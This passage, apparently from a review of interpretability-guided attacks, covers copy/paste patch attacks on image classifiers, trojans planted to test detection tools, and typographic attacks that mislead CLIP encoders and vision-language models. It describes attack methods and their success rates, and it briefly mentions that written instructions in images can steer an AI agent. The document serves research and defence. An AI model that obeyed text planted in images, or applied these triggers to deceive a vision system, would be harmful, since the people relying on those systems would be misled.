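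The two methods did produce different kinds of word. A search over class names can return only class names or parts of them, such as "shark" from "great white shark", so it could not have returned "meow" or three dollar signs. It would probably have found "trash" if it had included synonyms for "waste container". The difference matters for defence because a filter that rejects any image containing a class name would stop "pizza" and "iPod" but not "meow" or the dollar signs.

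A wider search would close part of this gap. Writing each of 10,000 common English words on 1,000 photographs takes 10 million classifications and tests every word against every class. This would find "meow" if the list included it, but would miss the dollar signs unless someone thought to add symbols. Voss did a related study of how the neurons respond to images of dictionary words. According to the contribution list, she did this after finishing the work on attacks, so the team probably chose its three neuron-guided attacks without a complete list of the words each neuron responds to.

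Common sense could also have suggested the attacks, since most children know that cats meow and that piggy banks hold money. Goh and colleagues remark that even six-year-olds could carry out a typographic attack. To find out how much the neurons contributed, someone could ask people who have never seen them to write down a few words for each class, then test those words in the same way. If their words worked as well as "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs, the neurons would have added little to the choice of words.

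Some of CLIP's neurons suggest attacks that common sense and a list of class names would not. The neuron that responds to waste containers and the word "trash" also responds to necklaces. By the same reasoning that led from dollar signs to piggy banks, writing "trash" on a photograph should raise the score for "necklace", provided that this class has a positive weight on the neuron. Adding a necklace should likewise raise the score for "waste container". The effects might be too small to change the top class, but even a measurable rise would be hard to explain without the neuron, and would be CLIP's nearest equivalent to the baseball patch. The article on CLIP's neurons doesn't mention anyone trying either test.

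### Earlier flaws that inspection exposed

Before the article on CLIP's neurons came out in 2021, researchers had already exposed flaws in other networks by looking inside them, though they did not always go on to build an attack. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) used optimisation to produce pictures of what a network associates with a class. Their pictures of dumbbells all included a muscular arm. *Inceptionism* suggests that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without someone holding it. If so, a dumbbell lying on the floor should get a lower score than one in a hand, and an empty-handed arm should get a higher score for "dumbbell" than most other objects. Both predictions would be easy to test, but *Inceptionism* reports neither test, so the flaw was left unconfirmed.

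Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin while avoiding hazards. They found moments when the network "hallucinated" a feature that was not on the screen. These hallucinations explained some errors in its estimate of future reward, but were too brief to change how the agent played. The finding didn't lead to an attack. The researchers instead tested their understanding by editing the network's weights by hand to blind the agent to particular hazards, then checking which hazards made it fail. This is good evidence about what the features do, arguably better than an attack would provide, because the edits change the features directly. But it doesn't test the hallucinations with a constructed input.

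The closest parallel to the baseball is a copyright tag that appeared in a corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs in one dataset. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used heatmaps, which mark the parts of a single photograph that contributed most to a classifier's answer. The heatmaps for an older type of classifier, not a deep neural network, highlighted the tag in horse photographs. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer labelled the photograph "horse", and when they added the tag to a photograph of a car, it labelled the car "horse".

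The tag is the only one of these three flaws that researchers tested with a constructed input, probably partly because they had found it with heatmaps. A heatmap marks something already in a photograph, so the researchers could copy the tag exactly. With an optimised picture, a person first has to guess which real object it resembles. The tag was also the easiest of the three flaws to find without inspecting a classifier, since anyone looking through the horse photographs could have seen it, but the heatmaps gave the researchers a reason to look in the corner.

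## Searching for copy/paste attacks systematically

Carter and colleagues reported working patches for only three pairs of classes, so it was unclear whether these were lucky finds or a small sample of a common weakness. Other researchers have since designed copy/paste attacks with different tools, and in 2022 a program found thousands of working patches without anyone looking inside the network. These attacks are common between similar classes and rare between unrelated ones.

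### From descriptions of neurons to attacks

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the picture of a neuron with a logical description, such as "water or river, and not blue". They studied a ResNet-18, a convolutional network that had learned to classify photographs by scene, for example as "corridor" or "swimming hole". The method needs a second set of photographs in which people have labelled the pixels with concepts, 1,105 of them in this case. For each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, it marks the pixels where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% and looks for the description that best fits the marked area. The measure of fit is

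$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

where $M$ is the set of marked pixels and $L$ the set of pixels the description applies to. The search starts from single concepts and extends the ten best descriptions at each step with "and", "or" or "not".

The average score was 0.059 with one concept per neuron and 0.099 with up to ten. Even the longer descriptions fit loosely, with an overlap of only about a tenth of the combined area on average. But they did correct some mistakes. For example, a neuron that looked like a bullring detector turned out to respond to sports fields in general. In a sample of 128 neurons, Mu and Andreas judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

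To design an attack, the researchers found the neurons with the largest weights for a scene and looked for neuron descriptions that didn't fit that scene. One neuron that supported "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the network's prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". Another neuron supported "swimming hole" and responded to water that isn't blue, and turning the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto".

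Mu and Andreas also tried these images on three other networks trained on the same photographs. The blue water fooled many of them, but the igloo did not work across models. They infer that the first error comes from a bias in the training data and that the second is peculiar to one network. Trying an attack on other networks is therefore an easy way to distinguish a learned co-occurrence from a multi-use feature, though not a certain one, because two networks can learn the same confusion independently. If the pasted object was too small, the original class remained the top prediction. Otherwise the igloo worked quite reliably, more so than a patch that turned "street" into "fire escape".

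The method also worked on a network that classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and supported "contradiction". In one pair, the first sentence described three women preparing a meal, and the second said that the ladies were cooking. When Mu and Andreas changed the second to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the correct answer became "neither", but the network output "contradiction". In this network, accuracy tended to be lower when easily described neurons were active (a correlation of −0.60), while in the scene classifier it tended to be higher (0.31). A simple rule about which words appear can't determine whether one sentence implies another, so a neuron that fits such a rule well probably implements a shortcut.

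These descriptions can only use concepts that somebody has labelled. A neuron for baseball stitching would get a poor description if nobody had labelled stitching. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, add that the descriptions cover only a neuron's highest activations, a limitation they share with optimised pictures.

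Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, removed the fixed list. They showed people the image regions that most activated each of about 20,000 neurons and asked what the regions had in common. From the answers they trained a model, MILAN, to describe new neurons in ordinary English. Given a neuron's top 15 regions $E$, MILAN looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

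$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term is high if a person would probably describe these regions that way. The second favours specific descriptions over ones that would suit almost any neuron, and $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 0.2, controls how strongly. *CoSy* (2024) notes that MILAN relies on a purpose-built collection of human descriptions, which limits it on tasks beyond that collection.

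MILAN's description of one neuron that responded to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. An attacker would need that part, because the unexpected second meaning suggests the attack. Deleting neurons that MILAN described with very dissimilar words reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs less than deleting random ones. Hernandez and colleagues used these neurons to repeat Mu and Andreas's copy/paste experiment and reached similar conclusions. Their three attacks on ImageNet classifiers were narrower than the atlas patches, because they designed each one for a single photograph.

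They also tested whether the descriptions pick out neurons that affect decisions. They trained a new network on ten ImageNet classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the training images. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test images with randomly chosen class names, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons they examined, and deleting 13 of those raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. The gain was 3.1 points when they decided how many neurons to delete without using the misleading images. Deleting neurons chosen in the same way but without the descriptions raised accuracy by less than one point. This is good evidence that the neurons affected the network's answers, although the researchers had created the flaw themselves.

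Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, automated both the descriptions and the attacks. They found that neither a neuron's direct effect on CLIP's output nor its overall contribution revealed its function, so they measured the part of its effect that passes through the later attention heads. For each neuron, this part is significant on fewer than 2% of images and lies close to a single direction in CLIP's shared space for images and texts. They could therefore write the direction as a combination of a few texts, which are often unrelated, such as ships and cars.

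Gandelsman and colleagues then generated images containing concepts that CLIP wrongly associates with another class. Suppose a neuron that raises CLIP's score for "car" also responds to some object found in harbours. CLIP might then classify a generated picture of a ship with that object beside it as a car. Unlike the baseball attack, this method doesn't require anyone to interpret an icon or find a photograph, so it can produce adversarial images in bulk.

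### Traffic lights, bees and elephants

A description of a neuron may suggest what supports a class, but it isn't specific to the photograph the attacker wants to change. In 2021 Casper and colleagues instead computed an adversarial patch first, then looked at it for ideas for copy/paste attacks. Ordinary adversarial patches are no use for this because they are full of patterns that nobody can name. So the researchers adjusted the numbers inside BigGAN, a network that generates realistic images, rather than adjusting pixels directly. The resulting patches contained shapes and textures a person could describe.

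To design a copy/paste attack, they computed patches that made a ResNet-50 misclassify photographs of one class as another, looked for parts of the patches that resembled a real object, and pasted in photographs of that object. The patches for turning "bee" into "fly" contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. Adding a traffic light to one photograph changed the network's classification from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

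People would be unlikely to guess this from what bees and flies look like. But the published examples are the six photographs, out of 50, on which confidence in the target class rose most, and the researchers allowed themselves ten natural patches for this attack. They also tried to get photographs of traffic lights classified as "fly". They did not limit themselves to ten patches for that attack, and the patches they tried did not produce the target class.

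For comparison, they made six feature visualisations of each class by maximising the class logit. Those for "fly" contained only limited hints of anything like a traffic light. The computed patches had suggested that adding a blue object would change the classification of an Indian elephant to African elephant, but the visualisations of "African elephant" were no bluer than those of "Indian elephant".

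Casper and colleagues suggest this is because a class picture shows a class's typical features, most of which the two elephants share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trunk raises both elephant logits by 5, while a blue object raises "African elephant" by 1 and lowers "Indian elephant" by 1. A picture that maximises the "African elephant" logit will show a trunk, but an attacker needs the blue object, because it changes the difference between the logits by 2 while the trunk leaves it unchanged.

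Casper and colleagues describe their class pictures as inspired by the activation atlas, but they did not build an atlas for the elephants, so the comparison is limited evidence against the method. The atlas plot that led to the baseball used activations from real photographs and the difference between two classes. A fairer test would either build such a plot for the elephants or optimise a picture for the difference between the two logits.

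They also used the computed patches to repair the network, training it to separate two classes on a mixture of patched and unpatched images. Accuracy rose by 38 percentage points for grey whales versus great white sharks, and by nearly 70 for frying pans versus woks and for snorkels versus scuba divers. They used only computed patches, so we don't know whether the repaired network would still mistake a whale with a baseball pasted on it for a shark.

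### Automating the search

The bee attack still needed a person to look at the patches and think of a traffic light. A year later Casper and colleagues replaced that step with a search through existing images. They call the method SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. For a chosen source class and target class, it works as follows:

1. Compute 30 synthetic patches with the image generator and keep the ten that most increase the network's confidence in the target class.
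2. Run those ten and 265,457 natural images through the network, and use each image's activations in the last layer before the logits as its embedding.
3. Find the 300 natural images whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to any synthetic patch. Leave out images for which the target class is among the network's own top ten answers.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class at random positions, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target class most.

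The second step compares images by their activations just before the logits. A traffic light and a synthetic patch of coloured circles may differ in most of their pixels, but if these activations are similar, the two images should push the class scores in a similar direction. The comparison gives less weight to neurons whose activations vary a lot among the ten synthetic patches, since the attack probably doesn't depend on them. The third step's filter is meant to exclude ordinary pictures of the target class.

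The researchers say that SNAFUE is much more efficient than a brute-force search, but they don't report running one. For a single pair of classes, SNAFUE takes far less computation. Its last step takes 15,000 classifications, plus the work of computing the synthetic patches, while pasting all 265,457 images into 50 photographs takes about 13.3 million. But the brute-force search covers all 999 possible targets at once, at about 13,300 classifications per target, while SNAFUE has to start again for each one. Someone who wanted a complete list of weaknesses for a source class might save no computation by using the network's internals.

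Casper and colleagues first ran SNAFUE on the nine earlier successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of. Three came from the atlas, three from Hernandez and colleagues, and three from Casper and colleagues' own earlier work. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine class pairs, and in most cases these contained features like the ones people had found by hand. It also found features that the earlier researchers had not identified. SNAFUE was run on a ResNet-18, while the original baseball attack was on InceptionV1, so the weakness between these class pairs is not limited to one network. However, the researchers supplied the class pairs, and SNAFUE only had to find the object to paste.

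### How common the attacks are

They then searched for new attacks. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they took the five classes the network most often confused with it as targets, which gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 patches. Each patch covered about 15% of the photograph. They defined the success rate as the share of patched photographs that the network assigned to the target class, minus the share it assigned to that class without the patch.

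| Patches | Number | Share with at least 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Similar classes, all ten patches per pair | 50,000 | 6.9% |
| Similar classes, best patch per pair | 5,000 | 19% |
| Control: pieces of target-class images | Not given | 10.4% |
| Clothing to traffic, all ten patches per pair | 1,000 | 0.1% |

For roughly one pair in five, the program found a natural image that changed the answer at least half the time. In all but one of the 5,000 pairs, some patch fooled the network on at least one photograph, so the hand-made patches were not isolated finds. The 6.9% isn't comparable with the atlas patches' 40% success rate, which is an average over patches and photographs. A patch that worked on 40% of photographs would not count towards the 6.9%.

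As a control for the 6.9% figure, the researchers cut patches from the centres of target-class photographs, which usually show the object, and kept the same fraction after screening. These patches worked more often than the natural images SNAFUE found. An attacker who only wants the network to answer "printer" for a photocopier would therefore do better, on average, to paste in part of a printer. SNAFUE is useful because it finds objects that a person would not connect with the target, such as the cats that made this network classify photocopiers as printers.

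The control is closer to a benchmark for an obvious attack than to a measure of how often any pasted object works. SNAFUE's patches did about two thirds as well as the control. To test how much the comparison of embeddings contributes, someone would have to screen 300 randomly chosen natural images and keep the best ten. If those did nearly as well as SNAFUE's patches, the synthetic patches and the network's activations would have added little. Without that test, we can't tell how much of SNAFUE's success comes from using the network's activations and how much comes from screening 300 candidates.

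The control also did far better here than pasted photographs of the target class did in the 2021 study. That study used random target classes and patches that covered a sixteenth of the image, and it didn't select only the best patches. The classes here were already similar, so a patch had a smaller difference in score to overcome. The screening and the final measurement also seem to have used the same 50 photographs, which would inflate the rates for both SNAFUE and the control.

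Attacks between unrelated classes were much harder. Casper and colleagues chose ten kinds of clothing as sources and ten traffic-related classes as targets, because a car's vision system might fail to notice a pedestrian. Only one of the 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs, although 54% worked on at least one photograph. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half. This suggests that the generator can produce combinations of features strong enough to make the network classify a sweatshirt as a streetcar, but that either few ordinary objects have them or SNAFUE fails to find the ones that do.

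Among similar classes, the patches showed both learned co-occurrences and multi-use features. Patches of young children made the network classify a bicycle built for two as a tricycle, presumably because children and tricycles appear together in the training photographs. Patches of black and white birds supported "killer whale", and patches of red or orange cars supported "fiddler crab". In these two cases, as with the baseball, the network confused things that look alike.

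A person still has to work out what the ten patches for a pair have in common. Casper and colleagues tried to automate this too, by captioning the images with one model and having ChatGPT summarise the captions. It worked for cats and children, but for a set of patches with parallel lines ChatGPT reported no clear common theme. Sometimes people can't tell either. The patches that made the network mistake one breed of dog for another contained brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, any of which might have been responsible. Other patches passed the filter even though they showed unsurprising objects, such as the African elephants that made the network classify hippopotamuses as Indian elephants.

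### Flaws planted on purpose

Counting successful attacks doesn't show how many flaws a method misses. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore planted 12 flaws in a ResNet-50 and checked whether people could find them. Each flaw was a trojan, which makes the network give a chosen wrong answer when a chosen trigger appears in the image.

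The researchers planted the trojans by altering a small share of the training images and training the network for two more passes over the whole set. For four of the twelve trojans, they pasted a small picture into one image in 3,000 and changed the label, so that the network learned to label images with a smiley face "bullfrog", for example. For another four, they redrew the whole image in a particular style, such as the texture of elephant skin. For the last four, they only changed the labels of images that already contained a certain object. After that training, the network classified 30.8% of images containing a fork as "cicada". Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points. Some triggers worked only on one class of image. For instance, a green star made the network classify a wallet as "orangutan", which is the closest parallel to a baseball on a whale.

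They then tested nine tools that create or search for images likely to trigger a class. For each tool, 100 people looked at ten of its images per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. Four of the nine tools were forms of feature visualisation, which differed in two ways:

- Two of them visualised the output neuron of the target class, and the other two visualised neurons in the layer before it.
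- In each of these pairs, one tool built the image from frequency patterns, as in Olah and colleagues' standard method, and the other had a small neural network draw it.

Both tools that used frequency patterns were among the worst of the nine. Visualising the target class with an image-drawing network was among the best, along with SNAFUE and two kinds of generator-made patch. The network under study was the same in each case, so how well feature visualisation worked depended heavily on how the image was produced.

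Pictures of the inner neurons helped less than pictures of the target class and failed to reveal the trigger, even though the researchers had chosen neurons that supported the class. They had doubled each neuron's activation and kept the ten that raised the class's score most. Casper and colleagues think that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern of several neurons, and that pictures of single neurons mostly show features irrelevant to the trigger. An activation atlas shows such patterns, but the researchers did not test one.

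With the best tool, people chose the right answer only 49% of the time. If each person either recognised the trigger or guessed, they recognised it in about 42% of cases. The multiple-choice format probably makes the tools look better than they are, since picking a fork from eight options is easier than thinking of a fork. No tool worked for the style trojans. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because this kind of training creates an unusually strong link between the trigger and the network's answer. However, when the researchers put the four pasted triggers among SNAFUE's candidate images, it returned the right one in its top ten in only two cases.

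Heatmap methods like the one that exposed the copyright tag on horse photographs did poorly in a related test. The researchers tested 16 such methods on images that already contained a pasted trigger, and most struggled to highlight the trigger better than a program that only detects edges.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) opened the problem to others and reported the results in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. An improved generator-based method, RFLA-Gen2, beat the 49%. The network also contained four secret trojans, which entrants could identify "by any means necessary". The triggers were a spoon for "lawn mower", a carrot for "drum", a chair for "coho salmon" and a potted plant for "punching bag".

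| Entry | What it produces | Secret triggers identified |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Natural images | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Feature visualisations of the class | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | Computed patches, redrawn by an image generator | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | A ranked list of words | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Generated patches | 4 of 4 |

Prototype Generation shows that feature visualisation can find planted flaws, but only after changing the usual objective of maximising the class logit. Under that objective, stronger features the network had learned from ordinary photographs tended to hide the trojan. This fits the explanation for the elephants, where the features typical of the class also left no room for the one an attacker needed.

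TextCAVs doesn't use pictures at all. It learns a linear map from CLIP's text embeddings to the activations of the network under study, which turns any word into a direction $v$ in activation space. The network's sensitivity to that concept for class $c$ is then

$$S_c = v \cdot \nabla_h z_c$$

where $h$ is the layer's vector of activations. This is the attribution formula of the activation atlas with the direction for a word in place of an observed activation, so a person can type "spoon" and see whether it supports "lawn mower". *TextCAVs* (2024) presents the result as a sign of the method's potential for interactive debugging. But when the method runs automatically, it ranks words by how much more sensitive the altered network is than a normal one. RFLA-Gen2 compares the two networks as well. Nobody has a version of InceptionV1 without the baseball flaw, so these methods had help in the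 competition that they wouldn't have with a naturally occurring flaw.

All five entries used the network's internals, though that may not have been necessary for these four trojans. The network classified about 24% of images containing a spoon as "lawn mower", so someone could have run it on a large collection of household photographs and looked through the ones it misclassified as lawn mowers. The spoons would probably have stood out. This method uses only the network's outputs and works for any trigger that is common in the collection. It would be much less likely to find the green star, because a photograph would have to contain both the star and a wallet.

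## Typographic attacks on models since 2021

Mu and Andreas's igloo attack did not transfer to other networks, so claim (5), that the procedure works on other models, needs separate evidence. Writing on objects transfers much better. It misleads most image encoders built like CLIP and many larger models that pass an encoder's output to a language model. The share of photographs affected ranges from a few percent to about two thirds.

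Goh and colleagues claimed that the attack works only on models with multimodal neurons, which respond to both a word and the thing it names. Their claim allows that some models with these neurons may not be misled. A model that has no such neurons but still classifies images by the writing in them would refute it.

Writing that gives an AI agent instructions is a different failure, because the model reads the text correctly and then obeys it.

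### Photographs with a word beside the object

Materzyńska and colleagues' 2022 test set has 180 photographs of 20 objects, with only eight different misleading words, so a result could depend heavily on one or two words. PAINT, from the same year, has 87 words but only 110 photographs. RTA-100, from 2023, has 1,000 photographs of 100 objects, with 100 words.

The largest set of photographed typographic attacks is SCAM, which Westerhoff and colleagues published in 2025. Nine people with nine different phones photographed objects in homes, in shops and on streets, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten English word. The set has 1,162 photographs, 660 kinds of object and 206 attack words, some of which matter for driving, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn".

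The researchers also made two altered copies of every photograph. In one they painted over the writing in the colour of the note, and in the other they put the word back in a computer font. The painted copy is a good control because only the writing is missing.

They tested 99 encoders by zero-shot classification with two possible answers, the object and the attack word. Guessing would score 50%, so an encoder that scores below 50% chooses the word more often than the object. These scores aren't comparable with the success rates from 2021, when an attack succeeded only if the target class outscored every other ImageNet class.

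RN50x4, the model whose neurons Goh and colleagues examined, was correct on 98.2% of the photographs without writing and 32.9% of those with it. So a single handwritten note made it choose the written word about two thirds of the time. Across all 99 encoders, handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and larger notes lowered it more.

Typed words lowered accuracy by 36 points. Westerhoff and colleagues consider typed text a reliable stand-in for handwriting. Among encoders that scored above 90% on photographs without writing, typed text caused an error in 95% of the cases where handwriting did. But it also caused errors on about 150 photographs where handwriting did not, so tests with typed text probably exaggerate how easily handwriting misleads an encoder.

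### Which encoders choose the word

Some of the 99 encoders lost no accuracy. Their training had been very short, as a comparison of four encoders shows. All four learned from CommonPool, an unfiltered collection of web images and captions, but their training used very different numbers of examples.

| Training examples seen | Encoder | Correct without writing | Correct with handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
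| 13 million | ViT-B-32 | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| 128 million | ViT-B-32 | 88.1% | 89.8% |
| About 1 billion | ViT-B-16 | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| 13 billion | ViT-L-14 | 99.5% | 74.7% |

A ViT, or Vision Transformer, cuts the image into square patches, and the last number in its name is the width of a patch in pixels. The larger encoders used in the larger training runs don't explain the pattern, because the same encoder, ViT-B-32, trained on a filtered selection from the same kind of data, lost nothing after 128 million examples and almost 20 points after 13 billion. An encoder apparently starts to recognise objects well before it learns to read, and writing misleads it only after it has learned to read.

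Training data also affects how vulnerable a model is. Six ViT-B-16 encoders were trained on about the same number of examples from CommonPool, and all scored around 98% on images without writing. On images with handwriting, their accuracy ranged from 71% to 92%. The encoder that scored 71% was trained on image-caption pairs that an OpenAI CLIP model had rated as good matches. A model that can read will give a high rating to a picture containing the words of its caption, so this filter probably selected many such pictures. Westerhoff and colleagues also think the filter passed CLIP's weakness on to the new encoder. Among the ViT-L-14 encoders, the same kind of filter lowered accuracy under attack from 75% to 58%.

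Other comparisons of training data are harder to interpret. Under attack, ViT-B-16 scored 69% after training on LAION-2B, another web collection, and 89% after training on unfiltered CommonPool. But the LAION encoder was trained on about 34 billion examples and the CommonPool encoder on about one billion, so the amount of training may explain the difference.

OpenAI's CLIP models did worst at every size. Its ViT-B-16 scored 40%, while the same design scored 59% to 69% when other groups trained it on 400 million image-text pairs, as many as OpenAI used.

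Smaller patches seem to make an encoder more vulnerable, perhaps because they preserve the thin strokes of letters. The fairest comparison is between ViT-B-32 and ViT-B-16, which differ mainly in patch size. The published results include versions of both models trained on the same six datasets. ViT-B-32, which has larger patches, was more accurate under attack for five of these datasets. The exception was LAION-400M, where ViT-B-32 scored 63% and ViT-B-16 scored 69%.

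Patch size may also explain most of the advantage that Westerhoff and colleagues report for ViTs over convolutional networks. OpenAI's four ViTs averaged 44% accuracy under attack, compared with 36% for its five convolutional networks. Without ViT-B-32, which scored 61%, the ViT average falls to 38%.

SigLIP is a variant of CLIP with a different training objective, and it tends to be less vulnerable. One SigLIP version of ViT-B-16 scored 81% under attack, but it was trained on different data, so the objective may not be the reason. In two comparisons on the same data, SigLIP beat CLIP by one point with a small encoder and by twelve with a large one.

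Making the encoder larger doesn't help. Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable relation between an encoder's size and the accuracy it lost. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five sizes of CLIP encoder, all trained on LAION-2B. They used the three older photograph sets and a new set of ImageNet photographs to which an image-editing model had added realistic writing. Every encoder scored between 46% and 62% on every set, and the largest was the best on two sets and below average on the other two.

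### Reading and multimodal neurons

These results fit Goh and colleagues' claim, but they don't test the part about neurons, because none of the benchmarks included a search for multimodal neurons in the encoders. They show the weaker claim that a model must be able to read before writing can mislead it.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) pasted a wrong class name onto ImageNet photographs and trained linear probes to recover either the object or the word from each layer of several CLIP encoders. In the last layer, the probe for the word was more than 99% accurate at every model size tested. Information about the object built up gradually through the layers, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half.

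A probe can succeed at this without any multimodal neuron, since it only needs the encoder to represent different words differently. The attacks in SCAM can also succeed without one. The attack word is one of the two possible answers, and an encoder could match the writing to that answer with one set of neurons for the word "taxi" and another for photographs of taxis.

Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, designed word pairs that separate a word's appearance from its meaning. Some pairs are synonyms that look different, and others look alike but mean different things. An attack with synonyms would test Goh and colleagues' claim better than SCAM does. If writing "cab" on a note raised the score for "taxi" as much as writing "taxi" did, spelling alone couldn't explain the effect.

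A possible counterexample is the network that Hernandez and colleagues trained on photographs with class names in the corner. Wrong class names misled it. The network was trained without captions, and it could have learned each class name as a visual pattern, without neurons that responded to both the word and the object. Nobody has checked whether it had such neurons. If it didn't, the claim is false as stated, though it could still hold for models that learn to read from captions.

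### When a language model gives the answer

A vision-language model passes the output of an image encoder to a language model, which answers questions in words. Multimodal neurons can arise in the language model as well as in the encoder. In 2023 Schwettmann and colleagues found neurons in a language model trained only on text that turned information from images into related words, even though the attached image encoder had been trained without text.

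*Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024) tested early vision-LLMs, including GPT-4V and LLaVA 1.5, with misleading text that the models helped choose. Westerhoff and colleagues showed twelve newer models images from SCAM and asked which of two things each image depicted. The word on the note is clearly a wrong answer because the question is about what the picture shows.

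| Model | Correct without writing | Correct with handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with Llama 3, 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
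| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

GPT-4o lost less than three percentage points, or about 31 of 1,162 photographs. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that larger language models reduce the weakness, and the largest LLaVA and Gemma models do much better than the smaller ones. But larger models didn't always do better. LLaVA did no better with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion, Gemma got worse between 4 and 12 billion, and the 90-billion Llama did worse than the 34-billion LLaVA. Models of different sizes often differ in other ways too, such as their training data.

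SCAM may also make these models look safer than they are, because its attack words are unrelated to the objects. *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) introduced RIO-Bench, a benchmark that varies how closely the word is related to the object. Each question asks which of four objects is in an ordinary photograph, to which the researchers have digitally added the name of one of the wrong answers. Qwen2.5-VL was right 71.5% of the time when the word was only distantly related to the object, and 58.0% of the time when it named something of a similar kind, such as "fire hydrant" in a photograph of a traffic sign.

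The results below are averages over three degrees of relatedness. The last column shows results when the model is prompted to reason about the image before answering.

| Model | No added word | Added word | Added word, reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, 7B | 93.5% | 73.7% | 71.4% |
| LLaVA 1.5, 13B | 92.5% | 68.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 96.9% | 65.9% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 96.1% | 72.4% | 64.0% |
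| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B | 95.5% | 59.2% | 73.8% |
| SmolVLM, 2B | 92.1% | 51.3% | 57.6% |

Adding a word lowered the models' scores by 20 to 41 points. The same researchers also asked about text already in the photographs, such as the number on a sign, and on those questions a misleading extra word lowered scores by only 4 to 9 points.

Reading text better doesn't seem to protect a model from typographic attacks. Qwen2.5-VL answered 85% of the questions about text correctly and the smaller LLaVA only 50%, but Qwen2.5-VL lost more accuracy on objects when a word was added. Westerhoff and colleagues note that reading and robustness both improve in larger LLaVA models, but they also cite a study that found the opposite relation.

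Liu and colleagues tested more models on the same object questions in 2026, and a larger language model helped less than it had on SCAM. With an added word, Qwen3-VL scored 70% with 8 billion parameters and 65% with 30 billion, although the larger version uses only about 3 billion at a time. InternVL3.5's score fell from 58% with 8 billion parameters to 53% with 14 billion, while Gemma 3's rose from 44% with 4 billion to 48% with 12 billion.

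### Encoder or language model

All the LLaVA models in SCAM use the same OpenAI encoder, which scored 34% under attack when it classified the photographs by itself. Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that weak encoders like this one explain why small vision-language models do badly. But the LLaVA model that pairs this encoder with a 34-billion-parameter language model scored 85%, so the encoder's output must contain enough information to identify most of the objects.

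For zero-shot classification, CLIP compresses the whole image into one embedding, in which a written word in the image can outweigh the object. A language model that accepts images usually receives a separate vector for each patch of the image, so it can in principle distinguish the text on a note from the object next to it.

Westerhoff and colleagues also trained a small LLaVA model with a different encoder, which lost only 25 points on SCAM when used alone, compared with 65 for the original encoder. The new LLaVA was no more robust. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 45% when the notes had writing on them, while the original's fell from 97% to 55%. They tried only one replacement and did not tune the training for it. The new model's lower accuracy without writing suggests that its encoder and language model were poorly matched.

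Waseda and colleagues retrained parts of two vision-language models on images with misleading words. In Qwen2.5-VL, retraining only the language model raised accuracy on such images from 66% to 98.5%, while accuracy was 62% after retraining only the encoder. In the smaller LLaVA, retraining the encoder raised accuracy to 84%, and retraining the language model raised it to 98%.

Liu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they switched off the parts of the encoder that respond most to text, average accuracy under attack rose by less than two points in every vision-language model they tested. Similar changes to CLIP encoders used alone had produced gains of 8 to 36 points. The two procedures were not identical, because most vision-language models lack the summary vector that the original method relies on.

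According to Westerhoff and colleagues, *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) had already suggested that the encoder works properly and that the fault lies in how these models connect images with language. That explanation now looks mostly right for vision-language models, though the encoder clearly has some effect. It can't apply to CLIP used alone, which has no language model.

### Changing the prompt

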